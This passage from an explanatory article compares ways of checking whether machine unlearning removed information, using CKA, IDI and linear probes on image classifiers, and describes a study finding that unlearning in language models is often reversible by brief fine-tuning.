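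Across the seven methods, the rank correlation between CKA with the retrained model and probe accuracy is about 0.3. It would be negative if higher CKA meant less recoverable information, but with so few methods, 0.3 is indistinguishable from no relation. POUR-P has the highest probe accuracy and almost the highest CKA. This fits its design, since it removes one direction from the features and leaves the airplanes clustered.

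### Random labelling on CIFAR-100

CKA with the original network can mislead in a different way. When *Erase at the Core* removed ten CIFAR-100 classes from a ResNet-50, random labelling had the lowest CKA of ten methods, 0.447, well below the retrained model's 0.726. This would suggest that it had changed the features most, but it also had the highest absolute IDI, 0.927, which indicates that it had removed almost nothing.

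Both conclusions appear correct. The published IDI has no sign, but the network still classified 31.5% of the forget set correctly, so it is unlikely to have removed more information than retraining would. Random labels could scramble the arrangement of the ten forgotten classes, which lowers CKA, but leave them easy to distinguish as a group from the other 90.

Across all ten methods in that test, the rank correlation between CKA with the original model and absolute IDI is −0.15. Without random labelling and SalUn, which also trains on random labels, the correlation rises to 0.67. On ImageNet, it is 0.65 with all ten methods. The two metrics agree moderately well, except where a method reorganises the forgotten classes without hiding them.

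*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* contains a similar case with a single forgotten class. On CIFAR-10 airplanes, SalUn changed the last stage of the encoder less than retraining did (CKA with the original model was 0.60 after SalUn and 0.21 after retraining). On CIFAR-100 apples, SalUn changed that stage more than retraining did (0.35 and 0.63). These scores would suggest under-forgetting for airplanes and possibly over-forgetting for apples. Averaged over ten classes, however, the linear probe recovered more after SalUn than after retraining on both datasets.

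### Reversible and irreversible forgetting in language models

The same question applies to language models, although there is no single class to probe. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), Xu, Yue and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to open language models, using text, code and mathematics, and then tried to restore the lost behaviour with brief fine-tuning. They compared the models' internal features using CKA and changes in the principal components, and also used Fisher information, which measures how strongly the output depends on each weight.

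Some models' answers suggested that they had forgotten, but their features remained similar to the original model's, and a little fine-tuning brought the behaviour back. Xu and colleagues call this reversible forgetting. In the irreversible cases, the features were much more damaged. High similarity to the original was therefore a useful warning that the forgetting was reversible.

Low similarity is harder to interpret because general damage to the network also produces it. UNSIR is an extreme example among the image classifiers. The probe recovered 54.2% of the airplanes from its features, but only 23.9% of the images from the classes the network was supposed to keep.
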